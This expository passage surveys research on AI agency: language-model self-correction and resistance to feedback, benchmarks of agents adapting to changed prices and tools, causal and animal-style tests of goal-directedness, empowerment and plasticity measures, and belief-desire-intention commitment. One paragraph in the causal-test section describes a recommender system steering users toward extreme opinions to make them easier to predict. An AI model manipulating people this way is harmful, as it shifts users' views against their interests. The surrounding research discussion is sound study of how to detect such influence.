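John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of responding to reasons in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on them. The model that calculated the best button in Schmied and colleagues' game but pressed a different one had something like receptivity without reactivity.

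Their subject is moral responsibility, and they set different standards for the two capacities. The process that leads to a person's action must be regularly receptive, meaning that it recognises reasons in a pattern that makes sense. If someone accepts that a fare of 350 euros is a reason to reject a flight, she should accept that 400 euros is too. The process need only be weakly reactive, meaning that in some possible situation it would lead her to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Without this low standard, people who knowingly act against good reasons would escape blame.

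A standard that a travel program could meet by reacting to one fare in a thousand would not be much use for judging it. Receptivity is more useful, because a tester can vary the fare and check whether the program responds in a sensible pattern. But a line of code that rejects any fare above 330 euros would also produce such a pattern, so the pattern does not settle whether the program recognises a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a close connection, on the standard view, between intentional action and acting for a reason, so whether the program recognises reasons affects whether its bookings count as intentional.

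### Correcting an answer

Experiments have distinguished a language model's ability to notice a mistake from its ability to repair it. In 2023 many researchers hoped that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after two rounds of criticism and revision.

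| Model | School maths, before | School maths, after | Common sense, before | Common sense, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Some of these differences are tiny. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered samples of 200 questions, so GPT-4-Turbo's losses amount to two or three answers. The large falls came from models abandoning correct answers. GPT-3.5 kept its answer on about three-quarters of the maths problems, but its changes more often made a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. Being asked to look for problems may also have pushed the models to change something.

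Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. But each question has five options, so a model that was told its answer was wrong and then guessed among the remaining options, twice if necessary, would reach about 88 per cent. Most of the gain could therefore have come from telling the model that its answer was wrong.

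*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) points to the same weakness, summarising a finding that models could not reliably locate mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. Outside comments can also mislead models. In the experiments in *Are You Sure?* (2023), models did worse after a user challenged their answers.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models repair many flaws without help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well a large and a small model improved flawed answers, with and without a user's comment on the flaw. In 2,000 answers with deliberately introduced flaws, the large model resolved the problem 86.3 per cent of the time without the comment and 95.6 per cent with it. The comment raised the small model's rate from 42.7 to 77.9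 per cent. In 1,000 more natural cases, it raised the large model's rate from 70 to 89 per cent and the small model's from 26 to 53 per cent.

The paper's title is stronger than these figures support, since the large model fixed most of the flaws unaided. It may have removed some of them by rewriting the answer without identifying the fault. The test was also easier than the 2023 one in an important respect, because every answer contained a flaw and the models had no fully correct answers to spoil.

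### Feedback that models fail to use

If models only had trouble noticing their mistakes, clear feedback would be enough to correct them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction* with five models from the Llama and Claude families. After each wrong answer, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but software masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the comments. The first model could try up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its context, but its weights did not change.

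Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, even the best models finished 15 to 25 per cent below the level they would have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 per cent. Explanations still worked much better than only saying that the answer was wrong, and raised Llama 4 Maverick's final AIME score by 26.7 points, to 73.3 per cent.

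Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the problems that the two Claude models never solved. It classified 63 to 100 per cent of these failures, depending on the task and model, as "feedback resistance" rather than the result of poor feedback. Human judges agreed with its classifications 96 per cent of the time. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options after feedback that these were wrong, so they had clearly received the information but failed to revise their answers accordingly.

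Apparent resistance to feedback may have more than one cause. In one task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of a different number system, and none got more than 20 per cent right after ten attempts. A model could accept that a step was wrong and still be unable to do the arithmetic, which would be a failure of execution. The researchers found no clear link between this resistance and a model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Generating 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

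### Changes in the middle of a task

An agent that books travel also has to adapt to changes that happen while it works. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on travel-planning tasks using a set of tools, each with a price. Some tools performed one step and others combined several, so an agent had to compare many sequences of tools to find the cheapest. Partway through, the researchers either changed the prices without telling the agent or made a tool unavailable and sent a message saying so.

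GPT-5 followed the cheapest route exactly in 95.5 per cent of five-step tasks when nothing changed. Price changes lowered its score by about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 scored 34.9 per cent. Losing a tool lowered each model's score by roughly 5 to 10 points, although it altered the cheapest route more than the price changes did. Qian and colleagues suggest that unannounced changes are harder because an agent must detect them before replanning.

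That explanation is plausible but does not fit all of the study's results. The researchers also removed some combined tools without announcing it, which had a less consistent effect, probably because it left fewer routes to compare. The scoring was also strict, since a route that cost even slightly more than the cheapest counted as a complete failure.

*AdaPlanBench* (2026) tests how agents revise plans when they don't have to detect violations themselves. The agents plan household tasks under hidden constraints, and the test reveals a constraint only when a plan breaks it. The agents must then revise the plan to satisfy every constraint revealed so far.

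*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested both detection and revision. An agent saw a series of cases, each a list of measurements, and chose one of four responses, ranging from mildest to strongest. A hidden rule determined which response was best. The agent could investigate the rule by inventing cases and asking how each response would score. At some point the rule changed without warning. One measurement that had mattered stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third began to have the opposite effect.

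The researchers scored eight models on a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice earns 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and Llama 3.1 8B only 8.1. Six models had learned enough for the change to lower their scores, by an average of 26.9 points immediately afterwards. All six partly recovered but finished 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

The models also described the rule before and after the change. In 36 per cent of the runs where Wang and colleagues could compare the two descriptions, they were identical. Some of these models presumably failed to notice the change. Others may never have discovered the measurements involved, so they had no belief to correct. Models were better at replacing a measurement than at reversing one. They got the replacement right but missed the reversal in 17.7 per cent of runs, while the opposite happened in 4.1 per cent.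 This looks like a failure to revise, but a reversal is also harder to get right because the model must know the direction of the effect both before and after the change.

When forced to investigate, the models tried an average of 54 different cases, up from 34, but their scores fell by an average of 2 points. Repeating an old query after the change was more useful, since a different result for the same case is direct evidence of a new rule. For most models, runs with more of these repeats had better descriptions of the change. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated more queries than Gemini 3.8 Flash and identified less of what had changed.

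The design made the change harder to notice than it might be in practice. The software removed completed cases from the models' context and left only the scores, so a model could not look back to see which choices had stopped working. Leaving the cases visible raised scores by 9.4 points on average, but it lowered the score of Qwen3.8-27B, which investigated much less in this version and may have relied on results from before the change.

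An agent can also notice a change, act on it and perform worse as a result. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) altered the tools on 123 real servers and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose performance dropped significantly. In one task, an agent had earned a perfect score by requesting all the train tickets between two cities. After the tool's description changed to recommend looking up station codes first, the agent searched only for trains between two stations. This left out most of what the user needed, and the agent's score fell to 5.

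### Lessons that go out of date

Stored memory raises the same problems over a longer time scale. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates services in 42 fields and changes their tools over six versions. The tools stay fixed during each task, so the benchmark tests whether lessons from one version help in the next. The agents keep "skills", which are written procedures based on past tasks.

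In the first version, all four existing methods of building skills outperformed the agent without skills, but one fell below it in the third and fifth versions. On tasks whose most efficient route had become longer by the third version, two methods scored zero on a measure of efficient success, compared with 11.11 per cent for the agent without skills. Because 11.11 per cent is one-ninth, the result may rest on very few tasks. The pattern is still understandable, since a stored procedure that calls a tool which no longer exists can be worse than no procedure.

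Qiao and colleagues also compared three ways of maintaining a library of skills. With GPT-5.5, agents completed 39.6 per cent of tasks when the library was left unchanged, 39.0 per cent when the system rebuilt it for each version, and 40.8 per cent when the system edited only what needed changing. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 33.9, 34.6 and 36.8 per cent. The differences are small, but editing also used 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than rebuilding. When a tool disappeared, the editing system marked the skill that used it inactive and kept the skill in case the tool returned.

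Improvements can be the hardest changes for an agent to notice. If a new tool does in one call what used to take three, the old procedure still works, so an agent that adjusts only when something goes wrong will keep using it. To find better methods, the agent has to try alternatives even while its current method succeeds.

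## Formal tests and measures of influence and adaptation

Benchmarks with shifting prices and changing tools measure how well one kind of system adjusts to a specific change. Researchers have also looked for tests that apply equally to a rat, a thermostat and a travel program. Some of these tests change the consequences of a system's actions and check whether its behaviour changes too. Others measure how much information passes from a system's actions to its later observations, or from its observations to its later actions.

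### A causal test for agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues turned their definition of an agent, which excludes ordinary thermostats, into an experimental procedure. In their example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

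They also use the rock to object to an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock could qualify as an agent. When a system has only two possible actions, any description of its behaviour is already very short, so an objective can do little to shorten it.

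Kenton and colleagues draw each situation as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Object-level variables take a value on a particular occasion, such as the flight the travel program books today and the time it lands. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the booking is the program's policy, and the mechanism for the landing time includes the airline's punctuality.

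Most mechanisms do not respond to one another. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in flat and mountainous countries. A policy that changes when the airline's punctuality changes is an exception, and the procedure searches for such links.

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

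pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

because it can either move right and find the cheese there, or slip left and find it there. The experimenter changes p and q and watches which way the mouse goes.

| p (moves as intended) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
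| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

If a mouse makes the better choice each time, its policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so the experimenter draws an arrow from each of those mechanisms to the policy.

To find the mouse's goal, which these arrows do not yet show, the experimenter cuts links between object-level variables. Suppose the mouse now gets cheese half the time wherever it ends up. If it stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. Getting cheese has no further effects in this graph, so there are no links left to cut, and the procedure labels getting cheese as the goal.

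The experimenter also makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. A mouse that chooses in order to get the cheese should then stop adjusting its choice to the cheese's location, because the choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up. If its choices still changed with the cheese's location, the procedure would not classify them as decisions. This step could give odd results for language models. A model will probably still name the better flight after learning that nobody will use its recommendation, so its recommendations would not count as decisions even when someone does use them.

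The mouse can adapt only to changes it knows about, so the experimenter has to leave each change in place for many trials. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent always chooses optimally, and another is that no two agents share a goal. When a person and a robot assistant both work toward the person's goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent.

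Few real systems meet these conditions, and the researchers claim only that the procedure is possible in principle. In a comment on zac_kenton's post about the paper, Tom Everitt, one of the researchers, wrote that the paper's main value was conceptual clarification and that it was almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms existed.

For example, a system that recommends content may push users toward extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had earlier proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks and, through them,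 the system's policy. The system would then adapt to the way its recommendations shift people's opinions, which suggests that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

### Whose adaptation counts

The result of the test depends on what is counted as part of the system. A thermostat does not adapt to a rewired heater, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the finished policy, which stays fixed after training. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

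Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. A programmer would have written the booking script differently for a different website, so the script and the programmer together count as an agent, as do a drain plug and its manufacturer. Looking for the smallest system that adapts is more informative.

Suppose the two flights swap punctuality rates, so that Flight A is on time with probability 0.70 and Flight B with probability 0.95. Flight A is now worth 120 euros and Flight B 390. If the travel program reads the new rates and books Flight B, the running system has adapted. If it keeps booking Flight A until developers retrain its model, the training process has adapted. If it keeps booking Flight A until a programmer edits the code, only the programmer has adapted.

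A language-model agent can read about a change and act on it without help from its developers, even though its weights stay fixed. Whether this counts as a new policy depends on which variables the analyst includes in the graph.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They suggest that language models belong in the last group because they learn from human text in training and from instructions in the prompt.

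They also propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many kinds of environmental change and how many changes of goal it can handle. In the flight example, a program that keeps booking Flight A loses an average of 270 euros per trip compared with one that switches. A program that switches after three trips has an expected loss of 810 euros. These figures give more detail than a verdict on whether the program is an agent.

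Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, require the change to happen inside the system itself. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, since even the best poker player can lose with bad cards. They sort systems into three classes according to how they process information. A Class I system turns each input directly into an output and has no memory. A Class II system has a memory but combines past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes as a result of the system's own activity:

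Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) + noise

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

I is the input, R is the output, T is the rule that turns the input into the output, and G determines how that rule changes after each output. Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent must belong to Class III, although not everything in Class III is an agent.

A very simple device can meet this condition. The paper's simulated example is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it received earlier. An ordinary memristor is in Class II, but adding a slow adjustment of its sensitivity moves it to Class III. The classes are also hard to apply consistently. The paper puts on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same kind of device, in Class II.

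### Goal-directed actions and habits in animals

A rat that presses a lever may be doing so to get food, or it may have formed a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. As *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out, the same action can come from either kind of control or from both, so observing the action is not enough to tell them apart. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of research on how rats learn mazes, dates the use of a test for this to the 1980s. Psychologists call the test outcome devaluation, and it has three stages:

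1. The rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. The experimenter makes the food less desirable, either by letting the rat eat until it is full or by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no food arrives.

If the rat presses less, psychologists classify the action as goal-directed, because the rat has combined what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the food. If it presses as much as before, they usually classify the action as a habit. The last stage has to take place without food, because otherwise the rat could learn from new experience that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a habit might weaken.

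A rat might also press less because it feels full or unwell. The version in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* controls for this with two actions and two rewards. The rat learns, for example, to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, and the experimenter then devalues only one reward. A general loss of appetite would reduce both actions, but a rat that knows what each action earns should cut back only on the one that earns the devalued reward.

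A second test, contingency degradation, keeps the reward equally desirable but breaks its connection with the action. Suppose a pellet arrives in half the minutes in which the rat presses the lever and never arrives otherwise. The experimenter then also delivers pellets in half the minutes without a press. Pressing used to raise the probability of a pellet by 0.5 and now has no effect on it, so a goal-directed rat should press less. In a stronger version, pressing prevents a reward that would otherwise have arrived.

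The amount of training affects the results. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adjust in both tests with little or no difficulty, while overtrained rats seem insensitive to both. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, from 2026, reports devaluation tests on mice trained to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Each mouse had 45 minutes of access to the flavour it had worked for before one test, and to a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

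Researchers have had trouble producing the same shift from goal-directed action to habit in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that the contingency test did not solve this problem. Failing to adjust is also weak evidence of a habit, because an animal may not have learned what its action earns. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, therefore looked for positive evidence by training rats to give a different response to each of two signals, with the same reward for both. The rats' responses did not change when the reward lost its value, but they did depend on which signal was present, as expected of habits.

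In the causal graph, devaluation changes the mechanism behind the outcome's value, and contingency degradation changes the mechanism that links the action to the outcome. But the mouse on the ice can learn about each change from repeated trials, whereas an animal in the devaluation test gets no such experience. An animal acting from habit could fail that test and still change its policy after enough trials with the new consequences. It would then adapt in the sense Kenton and colleagues require, only more slowly.

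### The same tests on artificial agents

A devaluation test can also be applied to the travel program. Suppose the user's meeting moves online, so that arriving on time is worth nothing. Booking Flight A is now worth −300 euros, booking Flight B −180 euros, and booking no flight zero. A planner that has this new information books nothing. A system that selects by learned action values still assigns 270 to Flight A and books it. Researchers commonly use the same two methods to model goal-directed control as planning and habit as selection by learned action values.

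However, a system can pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the successor representation, in which a system stores how often each state follows another and multiplies these frequencies by the states' current values. Suppose a system books a traveller one flight to a hub and another from there to a meeting. If it has stored that the first flight usually leads to the meeting, it can stop booking that flight as soon as the meeting loses its value. But if the airline cancels the second flight, the stored frequency is out of date, while a planner that works through both steps can take account of the cancellation. Changing the route as well as the reward therefore helps to distinguish the two kinds of system.

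*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reports a contingency test on a simulated learning agent called MDL-C. The agent has one policy that adjusts quickly and a second that gradually comes to match it if rewards continue. When the researchers broke the link between action and reward early in training, the agent quickly stopped responding. After longer training, it stopped more slowly, as animals do. The simulation shows that such a mechanism could produce habits, though other models also account for the effect.

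*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for language-model agents. The experimenter trains an agent by rewarding its actions, then makes the outcome worthless, either by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing it or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has value. The announced version is easier to run, but an agent that stops may only be following what sounds like an instruction. The paper also warns that a system can solve such a simple task in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about how the system works. The experiment therefore relies on further interventions on the agent.

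### Empowerment and plasticity

A different approach measures how strongly a system and its environment affect each other, without asking what the system is trying to do. It relies on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about observation O, measured in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once action A is known. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

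Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005 as the largest amount of information that a sequence of actions can carry to the observation that follows it. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and a light turns green after one and red after the other. If the agent presses each button half the time, knowing which one it pressed removes one bit of uncertainty about the light's colour, so its empowerment is one bit. If the light matches the button only 75 per cent of the time, empowerment falls to 0.19 bits, and if the colour is unrelated to the button, it falls to zero.

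This definition assumes that the agent settles its whole sequence of actions in advance. Capdepuy extended it in 2011 to agents that react along the way, using directed information:

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations already gave.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure again to cover any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations. It also defined plasticity as the information that runs the other way, from an agent's observations to its later actions. If the light changes colour at random and an agent always presses the matching button, each observation carries one bit to the next action. A script that presses the buttons in a fixed order has zero plasticity, and so does an agent that presses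 them at random, because knowing what either one observed does not help predict what it will press.

Empowerment is normally a maximum over all available policies, so it describes what an agent could do. Abel and colleagues also apply it to a single agent that already has a policy. The table uses this second version, measured in bits per step.

| Agent and light | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
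| Presses buttons at random; the light follows the button | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button that matches a randomly changing light | 0 | 1 |
| Presses buttons in a fixed order, whatever the light does | 0 | 0 |

### Two results about the measures

Abel and colleagues define an agent as anything that receives a history of actions and observations and produces the next action, possibly with some randomness. An environment does the same but produces the next observation. Swapping the two turns observations into actions and actions into observations. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity. An environment that ignores all actions has zero plasticity, so every agent in it has zero empowerment.

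The other result is a limit on how much of both an agent can have. Take a window of observations from step a to step b and a window of actions from step c to step d. For any single agent in any single environment, the paper gives the bound as

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min{(b − a) log |O|, (d − c) log |A|}

|O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions, and the logarithms are to base 2 if the answer is in bits. Both measures must cover the same two windows. The windows include their first and last steps, so the lengths in this formula should be b − a + 1 and d − c + 1. Otherwise the bound for a single step would be zero, and the button that carries one bit would exceed it. When both windows contain T steps, the corrected bound is

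empowerment + plasticity ≤ T × min(log |O|, log |A|)

With two buttons and two colours, at most 10 bits in total can flow from actions to observations and back over ten steps. The information that the two sequences share, given what came before, is exactly the sum of these two flows, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty in either sequence.

The proof that some agents reach the limit uses an environment that shows random symbols and an agent that copies them, so plasticity equals the limit and empowerment is zero. This construction requires at least as many possible observations as actions, and an observation window that is at least as long as the action window and starts no later. Swapping the roles of agent and environment gives maximum empowerment and zero plasticity.

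Abel and colleagues illustrate the cases in between with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the light gives the mouse no new information. Each room in between gives the mouse a little more control than the one to its left.

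"Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment" concludes that designers should balance plasticity and empowerment, since an agent needs plasticity to adapt to what it observes and empowerment to influence it. But only the sum of the two is limited. For an agent that chooses among 1,000 actions and receives at least as many possible observations, the limit is about 10 bits per step. Both measures can rise together when an agent is well below its limit. An agent can also alternate between adapting and influencing, as a travel program does when it reads the fares and then pays for a ticket.

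### Zero scores for predictable systems

Both measures depend on variation. In a fully predictable environment, every agent has zero plasticity, because its earlier actions determine everything it will observe. A travel program would score zero on a simulated website with fixed fares, even if it read every page and compared the prices correctly. A tester can avoid this by drawing the fares at random for each run. Abel and colleagues instead suggest measuring how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs rather than its actions.

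The mirror result implies a similar problem for empowerment. If a fixed rule determines an agent's actions from its observations, the actions carry no information beyond those observations, so the agent's empowerment under its own policy is zero. A thermostat of this kind scores zero even though it keeps the room warm, but it would score above zero if empowerment were measured as the maximum over all ways of operating the same switch.

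Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both non-zero plasticity and non-zero empowerment. Under this definition, a thermostat in a draughty room is an agent if empowerment means what the switch could achieve, but not if it means the information that the thermostat's own policy carries.

### Maximising plasticity

In September 2026, Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, adapted the Bellman equation so that a system could learn to maximise plasticity. They replaced the reward with the information that a new state gives about the next action:

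V(s, a) = max_π E[log(π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)]

After taking action a in state s, the agent arrives in state s′ and takes action a′. The policy π gives the probability of a′ once the agent has observed s′, and q is the average probability of a′ before that observation. Suppose there are two equally likely new states and the agent takes a different action in each. The chosen action has a probability of 1 after the observation and 1/2 before it. The log of their ratio is log 2, so the step scores one bit. A step with only one possible new state scores zero.

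Lucas and Precup prove that repeated updates converge on a single solution if γ is less than 1, and that the agent never needs to randomise to do as well as possible. Finding the best policy still takes a lot of computation, because the value of an action in one new state depends on which actions the agent takes in the others. With three actions and ten possible new states, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations for each preceding state and action. Lucas and Precup reduce the search by discarding combinations that cannot be the best.

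In a test environment with two states and two actions, the method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger test, the agent could cross a bridge to either of two rooms. In one room it could choose where to move, and in the other every move took it to a random square. It went to the room with random moves. The work is preliminary. Policies with the same value under the equation sometimes differed in total plasticity, so solving the equation is not quite the same as maximising the measure that Abel and colleagues defined.

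### Influence without a goal

In the random room, the agent reacts to everything it observes but cannot affect where it goes next. High plasticity can be just as useless in the travel program. If the program chose a flight according to the colour of an advertisement, and the colour varied at random between two options, one bit of information would flow from its observations to its choice, but that information would be irrelevant to getting the user to the meeting.

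Empowerment can also give the worse of two programs a higher score. Suppose one program always books Flight A, and another chooses between the original two flights by tossing a fair coin. The second program's choices carry one bit to the airline's records, while the first's carry none. But always booking Flight A is worth 270 euros on average, and tossing a coin is worth only 255. The number of bits also doesn't reflect what is at stake, since a decision to spend 300 euros and a decision to subscribe to a newsletter can each carry one bit.

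The causal test and the devaluation test provide better evidence of a goal because they change what an action achieves or what its result is worth, then check whether behaviour changes in response. They reveal little about how well a system carries out its choices. A travel program that stops booking flights when a meeting moves online would pass the devaluation test, but it might still enter the wrong date when it next buys a ticket.

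## When to keep to a plan and when to reconsider it

Deciding, acting and adjusting all take time, and a system that does too much of one can fail at the others. Suppose the travel program selects flights by the Boltzmann rule described earlier, which picks Flight A about 82 per cent of the time. Booking takes twelve steps if the program chooses a flight only once. If it chooses again before every step, and starts a new form whenever it changes flights, it needs about 56 steps on average, because it has to pick the same flight twelve times in a row. A program that never reconsiders finishes quickly, but if it chose Flight A at 300 euros, it will still buy the ticket when the fare rises to 350 or 500.

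Commitment is keeping to a chosen plan without reopening the choice at every step. Reconsideration is reopening an earlier choice because of new information. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents and long tasks, lists losing track of an earlier decision and drifting from the goal among the typical failures. The survey calls an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving representation of its goal and plan. A coherent agent can therefore change its plan, as long as its later actions follow the new one.

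### Why intentions resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions help agents with limited time and knowledge because they settle questions in advance. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this account into a design for artificial agents. They objected that decision theory treated agents as if they could compare all their options at every instant, and that most AI planners were designed as if the world would not change while they planned. Deliberation takes time, and the longer it takes, the more likely it is that the facts it started from have changed.

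Once the travel program intends to book Flight A, it can focus on how to do so and ignore conflicting options, such as a train at the same hour. When it arranges a taxi, it can also assume that the user will be on Flight A. The program loses these benefits if it keeps reconsidering whether to take Flight A, so Bratman and colleagues conclude that plans should be reasonably stable.

They also argue that plans should be partial, because an agent cannot foresee the details. A person can decide to buy a book before deciding which credit card to use. A partial plan also needs less revision. If an airline redesigns its website, an agent may have to revise "click the third button" but not "book Flight A".

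In their design, a compatibility filter blocks options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. A filter override lists conditions under which the agent will consider a blocked option anyway. For the travel program, one could be a rise of more than 20 euros in Flight A's fare. The filter has to use much less computation than deliberation, or it saves nothing. An agent is cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and bold when it does not.

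Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a repair robot that arrives at a faulty computer terminal carrying a new picture tube that it intends to install.

| What the robot finds | What it does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating |
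| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, the deliberation changes nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Keeps to its plan | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Keeps to its plan | No, it misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Keeps to its plan | Yes |

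No override can get every case right. Bratman and colleagues add that if an agent deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it might as well skip the deliberation and accept the new option every time. A less sensitive override wastes less deliberation but misses more opportunities, so a designer can only trade one error for the other. If tubes are very expensive, the robot should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up, even though it will sometimes waste time.

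### The belief-desire-intention loop

Designs of this kind are called belief-desire-intention, or BDI, architectures. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are results it favours, and intentions are the results it has committed itself to achieving. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give the control loop, shown here in slightly simplified form with labels for the three components:

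```
repeat:
    get the next observation                      RESPOND
    update beliefs                                RESPOND
    if reconsider(beliefs, intentions):           RESPOND
        find options                              DECIDE
        choose intentions from the options        DECIDE
        if the plan no longer suits them:         DECIDE
            make a new plan                       DECIDE
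    if any steps remain in the plan:
        carry out the first step                  EXECUTE
        remove it from the plan
```

The "reconsider" line lets feedback affect decisions. If the "reconsider" function always returns "no", the agent still updates its beliefs after every observation, so it may know the correct new fare for Flight A and pay it anyway. It also never tests whether the plan still suits its intentions, because that test comes after the "reconsider" line.

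The labels are approximate, since deciding whether to reconsider is itself a small decision and planning can also count as execution.

### Bold and cautious agents on a grid

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents experimentally in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid from Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent's success depended on how quickly the grid changed, how much information the agent had, how reliably its actions worked and how often it reconsidered.

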